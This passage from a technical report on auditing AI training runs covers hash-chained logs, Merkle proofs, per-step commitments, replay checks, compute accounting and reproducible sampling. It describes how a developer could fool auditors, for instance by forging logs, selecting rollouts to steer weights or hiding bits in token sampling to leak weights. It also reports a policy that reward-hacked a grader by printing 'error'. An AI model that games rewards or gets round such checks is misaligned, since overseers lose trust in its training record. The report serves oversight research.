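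The model may also train on only some of the tokens in a sample. DeepSeek's later system masks tokens from checkpoints that are too old, so they stay in the text but don't affect the weights. Training systems commonly mask tool replies too, since the policy didn't generate them. The system can also discard whole samples, including some short answers that finish early and would otherwise dominate the first batches. A log needs to record which tokens were masked and which samples were discarded, and why. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a pipeline that stores the task, the replay and the results of its checks with each accepted sample, so that a reader can see why it passed. An auditor would want the same for rejected samples.

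DeepSeek built its token log for recovery. It does not promise in either report to keep the text after training or to let outsiders read it. The later system deletes a rollout's intermediate results as soon as the rollout finishes, because they are no longer needed to resume it. A developer could delete the token log for the same reason. An audit rule would therefore mostly have to require DeepSeek to keep and protect a log it already writes.

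### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A developer can add records to an append-only log but can't change or remove old ones. In practice, the developer can alter any file on its own disks, but hashes can let an auditor detect the change.

In a hash chain, each hash covers the new record and the previous hash. For four rollouts, with $H$ as the hash formula and $\Vert$ meaning "joined to":

$$h_1 = H(r_1),\quad h_2 = H(h_1 \Vert r_2),\quad h_3 = H(h_2 \Vert r_3),\quad h_4 = H(h_3 \Vert r_4)$$

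Suppose the developer gives $h_4$ to the auditor and later removes a shell command from $r_2$. That changes $h_2$, which changes $h_3$ and then $h_4$, so the new $h_4$ doesn't match the auditor's copy. A hash shared this way is a commitment, which fixes the content without revealing it.

The auditor must already hold the hash, because a developer with the only copy of the log and its hashes could edit any record and recompute all the later hashes, or delete the last thousand records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a chain for larger events, such as the start of a fine-tuning run, the saving of a checkpoint or a manager's approval. Auditors would recompute the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or cut short the log. Recomputing is not enough if the developer has the only copy, but the paper also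 proposes lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service, which would fix this.

A chain is also awkward to sample from. To check $r_2$ against $h_4$, the auditor needs $h_1$, $r_3$ and $r_4$ as well, and in a log of 100 million rollouts that could mean fetching nearly all of them. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the records separately and then combining the hashes in pairs:

```text
            root
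          /      \
       h12        h34
      /   \      /   \
    h1    h2    h3    h4
    |     |     |     |
    r1    r2    r3    r4
```

Here $h_{12} = H(h_1 \Vert h_2)$, and the root is $H(h_{12} \Vert h_{34})$. If the auditor holds the root and asks for $r_3$, the developer sends $r_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor hashes $r_3$ to get $h_3$, combines $h_3$ with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, then combines $h_{12}$ with $h_{34}$ and checks that the result matches the root. The other three rollouts can stay private. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), such a proof needs about $\log_2 N$ hashes for $N$ records. For 100 million rollouts, that is 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

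The tree can also grow. If the developer adds $r_5$ and $r_6$, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to $h_{56}$. An auditor who kept the old root needs only $h_{56}$ to confirm that the first four records are still there, unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a standard for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, gives the general procedure for any two sizes of the tree. For a log that has reached 100 million records, the procedure takes at most 28 hashes.

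A developer could keep two logs and show a different one to each auditor. Laurie and colleagues treat this problem as outside the scope of their standard and tell users to trust the log's operator. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, however, the operator would have to maintain both versions forever, and two auditors could expose the deception by comparing the logs' roots. Auditors of the same developer should routinely compare roots.

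Timing matters more. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, explain that these methods protect only what the operator logged before it became dishonest, and that nobody knows when that happened. A developer has the whole run to rewrite the log if it hands over one root at the end of training, but only minutes or hours if it hands over a root after every weight update. The roots for the 158 updates in Fanucci and El Hassani's run would total about 5 kilobytes. Speed shouldn't be a problem either, since Crosby and Wallach's tree handled over 1,750 events per second, more than 40 times the rate at which Beam's system produced rollouts.

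The developer and auditor must also agree in advance on what goes into each hash. An extra space in a JSON record changes the hash without changing the record's meaning. Liu had to redefine which part of a training record to hash after the first format went wrong.

None of this shows that the log was true or complete when the developer wrote it, which is a separate problem.

### Storage and retention

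Fanucci and El Hassani's rollouts took up only 63 gigabytes, at four bytes per token. At the same rate, a run of 10 trillion tokens (100 million rollouts averaging 100,000 tokens each) would take 40 terabytes, which fits on two 20-terabyte hard drives, or four with a backup. Storing each token's probability adds four bytes and storing its mask adds one, for a total of nine bytes per token, or 90 terabytes for the run.

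| Text | Tokens | Tokens only | With probabilities and masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanucci and El Hassani's run | 15.75 billion | 63 GB | 142 GB |
| A large run | 10 trillion | 40 TB | 90 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pretraining data, for scale | 45 trillion | 180 TB | not applicable |

Careless logging can make a log much larger than necessary. In an agentic rollout, every request includes the conversation so far. If a rollout has 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens, the full conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but a log that saves every request in full stores 2.55 million. The server in *Avalon-M1* detects when a request continues an earlier conversation and appends only the new turn.

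Some data is too bulky to keep. Many large models send each token through a few of their sub-networks, called experts, and some training systems record which experts were used and keep that record until the weight update. If a 40-layer model uses eight experts per layer and recording each one takes two bytes, that is 640 bytes per token, or 6.4 petabytes for the large run. DeepSeek also found it impractical to store its teachers' probabilities for every possible token. A log can leave out both without losing any of the text.

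Checkpoints take more space than the text. A 9-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is 18 gigabytes, so saving a checkpoint after each of 158 updates would take about 2.8 terabytes, or 45 times the size of the text in that run. An auditor who wants to test the text against the model that generated it needs at least some of those checkpoints.

Verma advises logging every rollout when testing a model, but only a sample during training if the volume is too high. That is reasonable for debugging, but in an audit, a developer who chose which 1% of rollouts to keep could leave out anything it liked, and storage costs hardly justify keeping so few. The developer should keep the text as well as the hashes, because an auditor with only a hash knows that a record existed but not what it contained. The developer's declaration should therefore state how long it will keep the log, and that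 period should outlast the audit and any dispute about its findings.

### Reading the log

The text is much easier to store than to read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, that person would need nearly 400 years to read the 63-gigabyte log and 250,000 years to read the 40-terabyte log.

Software can do the simpler checks quickly. At one gigabyte per second, a machine can read 40 terabytes in about 11 hours and count the turns and tool calls in every rollout. *Avalon-M1*'s developers ran checks of this kind on 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days to look for reward hacking and broken environments. The programs looked for impossible events, such as a result arriving after a task had ended; suspicious commands, such as attempts to read the grading files; and many sessions with exactly the same score. In one environment,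 where the task was to build an interpreter for a type of program, 53 of 225 sessions scored exactly 28.74. The policy had learned to print "error" every time, which earned 75% of the best honest score.

The developers confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it, and they made 305 fixes. They first found many of these kinds of problems in the rollouts rather than through code review. An outside auditor could run similar checks on the tutor's log, though without the developers' familiarity with their own environments.

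An auditor needs a model to read the outputs for anything that a fixed pattern can't catch. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on an AI agent that read a model's outputs from different points in training to find when reward hacking began. In three successful cases, the agent surveyed the whole run, picked out a suspicious pattern, found a point before it appeared and a point after, and narrowed the gap between them. The hacks in these cases mostly left visible traces, such as repeated words or templates, and the researchers don't claim that the method would catch subtler ones. The method also needs text from the middle of training, so it wouldn't work if the developer kept only the first and last rollouts.

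False alarms are also a problem when the auditor is looking for something rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of forbidden rollouts and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. If a log of 100 million rollouts contains 1,000 forbidden ones, the classifier flags 900 of them and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct. If instead 5% of the log is forbidden agentic training, about 98% of the flags are correct, and an auditor could confirm the finding by reading a few dozen of the flagged rollouts.

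## Tying the record to the training run

Every line of the mathematics tutor's log could be true even if the developer left out a month of training on software repair. The weights can help reveal such an omission. Training is a calculation that starts from one checkpoint, takes in data and produces the next checkpoint. If the developer also used other data, the logged data alone won't produce the next checkpoint.

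### Proof of training data

Researchers first used this fact to settle who had trained a model. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, which Shavit describes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). A company saves checkpoints during training, along with the data it used between them. Someone who stole the final weights wouldn't have these records. To test the company's claim, a checker picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and sees whether the result is close to the later one.

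*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a harder case, in which the developer did train the model but wants to lie about which dataset it used. In what the paper calls a proof of training data, the developer gives an auditor a training transcript containing the ordered data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The auditor could check the transcript by repeating the whole run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore proposed tests that need less computing, which they describe as heuristics rather than proofs.

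They start by making it hard to invent a transcript backwards from the finished weights. A dishonest developer could claim that training began at weights very close to the final ones. It could also craft examples that push the weights in whatever direction its story needs, but to do that it has to know what the weights will be when the model sees each example. Choi and colleagues prevent both tricks with a seed computed from the dataset:

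$$s = H(H(d_1) \Vert H(d_2) \Vert \cdots \Vert H(d_a) \Vert r)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the examples, and $r$ is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so the developer has to commit to all the examples before knowing their order. If the developer later changes even one comma, the seed and order change, and the checkpoints no longer match them.

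The auditor then needs to check that the checkpoints fit the declared order. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. They measure this by comparing its loss, a number for how badly it predicts a text, on an example $d$ and on text held out of training:

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

For an honest transcript, $M$ is highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$. The auditor can test this with 1% of the examples in each segment between checkpoints. The test exposes invented checkpoints, such as averages of two real ones, because they show no memorization of the data that supposedly produced them. If a segment looks suspicious, the auditor can retrain it, as in proof of learning, and compare the resulting weights with the reported ones. Hardware noise will cause some difference even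 if the transcript is honest.

The main experiments used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. It trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text over 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Checking the seed and running the memorization test on 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much compute as training, if running a model takes a third as much compute as training it. Retraining one of the 18 segments would add another 5.6%.

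### Data that the developer added

For the tutor, the main worry is extra data. Choi and colleagues simulated this by secretly enlarging one segment, either by 50% with web text or by 5% with code from GitHub. The memorization test detected neither addition, because the auditor has no copy of the extra text and can test only the declared examples, which the model did learn from.

Choi and colleagues detected the additions by retraining the segment with only the declared data. The result was further from the reported checkpoint than repeat runs on the same data are from one another. An auditor still has to pick the right segment to retrain. The extra data moved the weights further than usual, so a plot of the distances between neighbouring checkpoints had a spike at that segment. But a developer could flatten the spike by leaving out some declared data, or perhaps by secretly lowering the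 learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Choi and colleagues have a separate test for missing data, but they concede that their defences would not detect a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

In their experiment, 5% of a segment was about 25 million tokens. Fanucci and El Hassani's agentic run used 15.75 billion tokens of rollouts. The models are too different for a direct comparison, but a developer who wanted a capable agent would probably have to hide far more tokens than the smallest addition that retraining caught.

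### Why reinforcement learning is different

Choi and colleagues exclude online reinforcement learning from their method, and Shavit sees no obvious way to extend advance commitment to it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats the limitation. The seed formula requires a hash of every example before training starts, but in online reinforcement learning the policy generates the examples during training. The answers it writes at step 100 depend on the previous 99 updates. The tutor's developer could commit in advance to the questions, the answer key and the code, but not to the policy's answers.

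Choi and colleagues have a version for data that arrives in instalments. The developer computes a new seed from each instalment and trains on it in the resulting order. A batch of rollouts resembles a small instalment, but the method works only if the developer can't predict what the weights will be when it trains on each example. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the current weights when it assembles the batch. INTELLECT-2 split each batch of 4,096 answers into 8 updates, so shuffling would decide only which of the 8 an answer went into, and the weights change little between them. A dishonest developer could make up a batch to suit the weights it already has.

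The memorization test also works poorly here. It detects text that the model predicts better after training, but the policy's own answers were already fairly probable when it generated them, and the update makes the worse ones less probable.

Several later schemes still fix the data before training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines advance commitment with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. In *OVIG* (2026), the public task description fixes the training path, so anyone can work out the batch order beforehand. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also has the client commit to the dataset at the start, although its prototype records a hash of each batch instead.

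*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closer to what reinforcement learning needs. Its system records a hash of the batch at every update, along with short fingerprints of the weights before and after. The fingerprint after one update must match the one before the next, so a developer who trains the model between recorded updates creates a mismatch. The system also replays about 1% of the updates. It detected secretly added text that Choi and colleagues' approach missed. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it lengthened training by at most 19%.

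That method doesn't seem to require the whole dataset in advance, so a batch that the policy generated a minute ago should work as well as one from a stored file. But Liu and Sharma tested it on pretraining, and it checks how a batch changed the weights, not where the batch came from. Their fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machine. It assumes that the developer can't tamper with this program, which is a strong assumption when the developer has a reason to cheat.

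Liu's log for small control tasks does cover reinforcement learning, weight updates included, but Liu doesn't claim that it certifies the original training.

### A commitment at every step

These methods suggest a substitute for advance commitment. The procedure below is a construction from published parts, not a tested protocol. Instead of committing once to all the data, the developer makes two small commitments at each step $t$:

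1. **Commit to the checkpoint.** The developer hashes the weights $W_t$ and the optimizer state (running averages that the training program uses to scale its updates) and sends the hash $c_t$ to the auditor.
2. **Fix the seed.** The auditor replies with a random number $b_t$, and both sides compute the seed $s_t = H(c_t \Vert b_t)$. The developer can't try out several seeds and keep the one it likes.
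3. **Generate.** The policy writes the batch of rollouts $B_t$. The seed determines which tasks it gets and every random draw it makes.
4. **Commit to the batch.** Before updating the weights, the developer sends a Merkle root that covers all the rollouts, their scores, and which tokens and samples it will leave out of training.
5. **Update.** The training program applies the declared rule $U$ and gets $W_{t+1} = U(W_t, B_t)$.
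6. **Repeat.** The developer hashes the new checkpoint, and the next step begins.

After the run, the auditor picks some steps at random and the developer opens the records for them. For each step, the auditor checks that $W_t$ would have generated $B_t$, either by regenerating the text or by using a token check. The auditor also checks that training $W_t$ on $B_t$ produces $W_{t+1}$, which is segment retraining with a segment one step long.

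Exchanging hashes takes little time. Fanucci and El Hassani's steps lasted about 100 minutes each, so waiting a few seconds for the auditor's number wouldn't matter. Storage is a bigger problem, because the auditor needs the full state at the chosen step. Xia and colleagues save it every few steps and replay forward from the nearest save. In reinforcement learning, this replay takes fairly little computing because the batches are already in the log. The auditor can skip generation, which takes 80% or more of the computing in large runs, and repeat only the updates.

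In systems like Beam's, where one rollout can span several checkpoints, the developer would have to fix each rollout's seed when the rollout starts.

The auditor also has to decide how closely the replayed weights must match the originals. Xia and colleagues require an exact match, which leaves no room for small hidden changes, and they reproduced all 2,100 steps they tried on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The software settings needed for this and the recording together slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% on texts of 512 tokens and by 50% on texts of 2,048 tokens, and agentic rollouts can be many times longer.

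### Does generated data bind itself to the run?

A developer can put any web page into a false pretraining record, but a false rollout has to look like something its checkpoint would have written. A forger would need algebra that checkpoint 211 could plausibly have produced, and that checkpoint has to follow from the batch at step 210, and so on back to the start of the run. Advance commitment might therefore seem unnecessary.

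Suppose the developer trains on shell sessions at step 210 but logs algebra instead. The developer can generate the algebra by having checkpoint 210 answer mathematics questions, and those answers will pass any token check. But when the auditor runs the update on them, the result doesn't match the developer's checkpoint 211, so the update check exposes the swap that the token check missed.

Checking plausibility does help against a forger who designs a batch to lead to the secret checkpoint, because such text would probably look nothing like the policy's normal output. But a forger could instead have the policy write 1,000 answers for each one kept, and select those that push the weights toward that checkpoint. Every selected answer would be a genuine output, and choosing one in 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, which is hard to notice in an answer hundreds of tokens long. As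 the Spanish example from Aden-Ali and colleagues showed, selection alone can teach a model something that none of the selected records contain. The fixed seed prevents this by allowing only one answer for each attempt, if the auditor can check which answer the seed gives.

Plausible text also doesn't show how a checkpoint was produced. The developer could pause after step 210, train the model on shell sessions for a week, then return to algebra. The only false link in the chain would be the one between checkpoints 210 and 211. All later rollouts would be genuine outputs of their checkpoints, and all later updates would be correct. Xia and colleagues make the same point about replay in general, that a corrupted state can pass through later steps that are each valid.

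The chain also needs a verified start and end. If the first checkpoint was already an agent, an accurate record of algebra practice proves very little. The record therefore has to go back through fine-tuning and pretraining to random starting weights, or to a public model that the auditor accepts. Shavit warns that a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. The hash of the released model also has to match that of the last checkpoint, because otherwise the developer could have trained the model further after closing the log.

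### How many steps to check

The formula for sampled records, $1-(1-f)^n$, also works for steps, with $f$ as the share that the developer falsified and $n$ as the number that the auditor checks at random. In a very long run, it gives:

| Share of steps falsified | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
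| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

A developer who spreads the shell sessions over the whole run will almost certainly get caught. The week of secret training between two steps is much harder to find. If that is the only false step in a run of 10,000, an auditor who checks 300 steps has a 3% chance of finding it, and would need to check 9,500 for a 95% chance.

A reinforcement-learning run can be short enough to replay in full. An auditor with one eight-GPU machine could replay all 158 of Fanucci and El Hassani's updates in about 11 days, and use random sampling only to check whether each checkpoint generated its batch, which takes more compute. A week of extra training would also move the weights a long way, and if the developer has kept every checkpoint, the auditor can measure the distance between each pair without replaying anything.

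Replaying from saved checkpoints makes an auditor more likely to catch an altered step, because the auditor also checks the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step. Xia and colleagues calculate that ten random checks in a 200-step run have a 23% chance of picking at least one of five altered steps. With a checkpoint every five steps, the chance that the replay covers at least one altered step rises to 55%. Replaying the extra steps takes more computing time. In a trial on a 100-step run, their auditor drew ten steps and found a false report at the eighth one it checked. By then it had replayed 34 steps and used about 40% as much time as the training itself.

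The auditor could also concentrate on steps that look odd. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how unusual their reported losses and weight changes were. When they secretly quadrupled the learning rate at five of 200 steps, an auditor using the ranking needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of picking an altered step, compared with 74 when picking at random. When they skipped five updates instead, the ranked method needed 92 checks in two of three runs, which is more than random selection needs. The developer also supplies the numbers used in the ranking and could smooth them. An auditor should therefore keep a good share of the checks random, and draw them only after the developer has committed to the whole record.

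### Testing the finished model for particular prompts

An auditor without a usable log can still test whether reinforcement learning used particular prompts. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the finished model with a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. Both models answer each prompt several times. A classifier then combines the difference in their success rates and the shift in token probabilities into a score.

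On competition mathematics, a prompt from the training set scored higher than an unused one 71% to 84% of the time, depending on the model and training method. Guessing would give 50%, and methods that look for memorized text reached 50% to 65%. On tool-use tasks, the test scored the training prompt higher about 70% of the time. The test works best on prompts the model had something to learn from. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 94% on prompts where training changed the model's success rate, and 49% on prompts the model could already solve every time. This helps an auditor who suspects that a mathematics model learned to repair software, since most of those tasks would have been new to it.

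The method gives weak evidence about any single prompt but stronger evidence about a group. With the threshold set to flag only 1 in 1,000 unused prompts, it found 7% to 15% of the used ones, and the test used only about 500 prompts, too few to measure such a low error rate reliably. For a group, an auditor can compare average scores. If scores are normally distributed and the method picks the used prompt from a used and unused pair 70% of the time, the averages for 100 suspected prompts and 100 comparable unused ones should differ by about five standard errors.

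The auditor needs the finished weights, the earlier checkpoint (or a close equivalent) and a list of suspected prompts. The auditor could start with public collections of software tasks, but the test wouldn't catch a developer who used private ones. Liu and colleagues trained their models on the same prompts up to 60 times. The traces grew stronger as training went on, so they may be fainter in a run that uses each prompt only once or twice.

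### Accounting for the whole data centre

Even a perfect chain of checkpoints covers only one model. The developer could have trained a second model on the same machines and never mentioned it. To rule this out, the auditor has to find out what else the developer ran on them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an approach called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what each chip did, and the auditor verifies some of the entries, for instance by repeating part of the work. The developer then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

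This works better for large runs than for small ones. The updates in Fanucci and El Hassani's run took 88 GPU-days. If generation took the usual 80% or so of the computing, the whole run took around 500 GPU-days. A cluster the size of Beam's largest configuration provides about 294,000 GPU-days in four weeks, so an agentic run of that size would use 0.17% of the total, equivalent to the whole cluster running for about 70 minutes. An honest developer can easily lose that much to faults. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a Meta training run with 419 interruptions in 54 days.

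A developer could also pad the register by declaring inefficient code, running a faster version, and using the time saved for something else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that auditors estimate the total work with power meters and similar sensors. The auditor would then need to know how fast the declared work could have run and how much power it should have drawn. The researchers list both as open research problems.

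Shavit proposes instead that the chips keep records. At random moments, firmware on each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips. The developer would have to produce a training transcript that explains every hash they found. Among 100,000 chips, finding a run the size of GPT-3 (about 3,640 chip-days on modern hardware) with 90% probability would take around 24,300 inspections a year. By the same formula, a run of 500 chip-days would take about 177,000, or nearly two visits a year to every chip. Shavit designed the scheme for very large runs and says it doesn't apply to small-scale training.

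Auditors could also monitor network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The auditor receives only hashes of the traffic, and the developer keeps the traffic itself. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that declared work explains it. If the developer misreports 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record, however much traffic there is.

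Cankaya and colleagues haven't yet built the hardware, but they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team, with the parts being cheap by comparison. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, aims to keep the cost of a full monitoring system below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

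A tap at the edge of the data centre would miss much of what the tutor's auditor wants to see. The policy, the shell environment and the training program can all run inside the building, so an agentic training run need not send anything out until the weights leave. Cankaya and colleagues accept this and aim to stop the results of secret work from getting out. Taps on the cables between the chips would reveal more, but according to the working draft, training sends so much data over them that auditors could probably record only random samples. Baker and colleagues list analysing this traffic as an unsolved problem.

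A developer can also sneak results out in permitted traffic by hiding a message in a model's random choice of tokens. Even if the auditor replays the answers, small numerical differences between machines leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second this way. At that rate, the 18 gigabytes of weights in a 9-billion-parameter model would leak in an hour. This is a worst case, and exact replay would prevent most of the leakage.

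All these systems will produce some false alarms. A hash can fail to match because of a hardware fault or a software bug as well as fraud, so a dishonest developer can blame a fault. The working draft recommends testing for common errors beforehand and agreeing on how an investigation would proceed.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research and development. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews much closer to ready. How well these work depends on how many people know about a secret run and how loyal those people are, and a run that takes only 500 GPU-days may not need many people.

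## Seeds and exact regeneration

If a developer commits to a checkpoint and a seed before its policy generates any text, an auditor can later run that checkpoint with that seed and compare the outputs. An exact match shows that the checkpoint could have generated the original text. If the developer couldn't choose the seed, a match also shows that the developer didn't select the text from many samples. On most systems, however, the same checkpoint and seed can produce different text on each run.

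Software generates each token in two steps. It runs the model to get a probability for every possible next token, then uses a random number, called a draw, to select one. Suppose the tutor's policy gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "then" 0.3 and "thus" 0.1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method, which lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and selects the token whose segment contains the draw. Here "then" covers 0.6 to 0.9, so a draw of 0.74 selects it. To regenerate the text, the auditor needs the same probabilities and the same draw for every token.

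### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. On a machine that keeps three digits:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100$$

$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101$$

When the machine adds the two small numbers one at a time, rounding wipes out each of them. When it adds them to each other first, their sum is large enough to survive rounding. Real formats keep different numbers of digits, but all of them have this problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that eight numbers that should add up to zero give 102 different totals depending on their order.

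A language model adds long lists of numbers in every layer, and changing the order of addition changes the rounding, which shifts the model's probabilities slightly. If the boundary between "so" and "then" moves from 0.60000 to 0.60001, almost every random draw still selects the same token. But a single changed token can alter everything after it. If rounding changed one token in 1,000, about 37% of 1,000-token answers would match the originals in full, and almost no 10,000-token answers would.

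### Other requests in the batch

The order of addition changes because servers process many requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the work depends on how many there are. Doing thousands of additions at once on a GPU does not by itself change the order. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit.

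Suppose a calculation adds up 1,000 numbers for each request. With hundreds of requests, the software can give each sum to one of the GPU's cores. With only one request, this would leave most cores idle, so the software may split the sum into four groups of 250 and add the subtotals at the end. The same request then gets slightly different probabilities on a busy server and a quiet one.

When the tutor's policy writes 4,096 answers in a single step of reinforcement learning, the batch shrinks as the short answers finish. An auditor who later reruns one long answer alone uses a batch of one. To repeat the original arithmetic on an ordinary system, the auditor would have to rebuild the whole batch, with every request starting and finishing at the same moment as before.

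The software can also divide up a single request in different ways. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads 100 tokens together and then writes 50 one at a time. If the model later reads all 150 together, as it does when an auditor feeds a finished answer back to it, the software groups the numbers differently. In models that send each token to a few of many experts, the effect can be larger than rounding. Limits on how many tokens each expert can take may let other requests affect which experts a token uses (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*).

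Xin and colleagues measured the effect on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems much like the tutor's. They ran a 30-billion-parameter model in SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, and changed only how many problems it handled at once. The model always took the most probable token, so it made no random draws. Across three load levels, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33.

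### Draws that don't match

Even with identical probabilities, the auditor's random draws can differ from those made during training. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU come with different random number generators, so the same seed produces a different sequence on each. On a single GPU, the sequence can also depend on how the software splits the work among parallel lanes.

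A conventional random number generator keeps a state that advances with each draw. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) demonstrates this by sampling repeatedly from the same prompt without resetting the generator. The tokens vary because each call uses the next number in the sequence. To repeat one of them, the auditor needs the generator's state just before that call, and the original seed alone isn't enough to restore it.

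The developer's software and the auditor's software may also use different numbers of random draws to generate the same text. Rinberg and colleagues describe this in Ollama, a program for running models. Developers often discard improbable tokens before sampling. If only one token is left, Ollama takes it without using a draw, while other programs use one anyway. Suppose the sequence of draws begins 0.31, 0.84, 0.07 and only one token is possible at the second position. Ollama uses 0.84 for the third token, while the auditor's program uses 0.07 and stays one draw ahead from then on.

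Some programs make many random draws to select each token. vLLM, another common server, makes one for every entry in the model's vocabulary. An auditor who has the right seed but uses a different sampling method will get different text, so the declaration has to name the sampling program and its version.

### Counter-based random numbers

A counter-based generator has no running state. It calculates each draw directly from the seed and a position:

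$$u_i = f(\text{seed}, i)$$

The auditor can get draw number 1,000,000 by entering 1,000,000, without generating the 999,999 draws before it. Donaghy and colleagues use this kind of generator because it gives the same numbers however many machines share the work. Each number is tied to a position in the data, so it stays the same whichever machine reaches that position first.

For the tutor, the position could be the number $k$ of the rollout and the place $i$ of the token in it. With $s_t$ as the seed for training step $t$ and $H$ as a hash formula:

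$$u_{t,k,i} = H(s_t \Vert k \Vert i)$$

The software reads the hash as a number and scales it to between 0 and 1. A sampler like vLLM's, which needs a draw for each vocabulary entry, would also include the entry's number in the hash input. An auditor can then compute the draws for rollout 868,452 without computing those for any other rollout. Skipping a draw also doesn't change the next token's draw, which depends only on that token's position. Rinberg and colleagues define their samplers this way, using a hash of the seed and the token's index.

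### One machine and many machines

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A calculation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and reproducible if it gives the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. Many machine-learning libraries have a deterministic mode, but an auditor whose GPUs differ from the developer's may still get different numbers.

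One cause is that processors can calculate $a \times b + c$ in two ways. Take $1.11 \times 1.11 - 1.23$ on a machine that keeps three digits. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets $1.23 - 1.23 = 0$. If it rounds only after subtracting, it gets $1.2321 - 1.23 = 0.0021$. The compiler for each chip may use either method. Chips also differ in how they handle extremely small numbers, and Apple's GPUs replace them with zero.

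In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software version, seed and data order, and with deterministic settings switched on. The models' weights still differed.

In their solution, the developer and the auditor both calculate with extra digits and regularly round the results, which usually removes the small differences. Occasionally, a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that two GPUs round it differently. For example, one GPU gets 2.345001 and rounds it to 2.35, while another gets 2.344999 and rounds it to 2.34. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor copies the choice. Srivastava and colleagues used this method to repeat training exactly across all three GPU types, though their largest language model had only 117 million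 parameters.

The number of GPUs can also change the text a model generates. Developers often split each layer of a large model across several GPUs, which calculate partial sums and then add them together. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one, two, four and eight GPUs. The text differed between these setups, and the score on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by more than 4%. Software that compensated for batch size didn't prevent these differences.

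Zhang and colleagues fixed the order of addition in the shape of a tree. For eight numbers, it is always:

$$((a_1 + a_2) + (a_3 + a_4)) + ((a_5 + a_6) + (a_7 + a_8))$$

One GPU can calculate the whole expression, two can take half each, or four can take a pair each. The additions are the same in every case, so the rounding is too, and the outputs matched exactly.

### Exact replay of generated text

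Batch invariance means that a request's output doesn't depend on the other requests in its batch. This matters for an audit by random sampling because the auditor can then rerun one rollout without the thousands that originally ran beside it.

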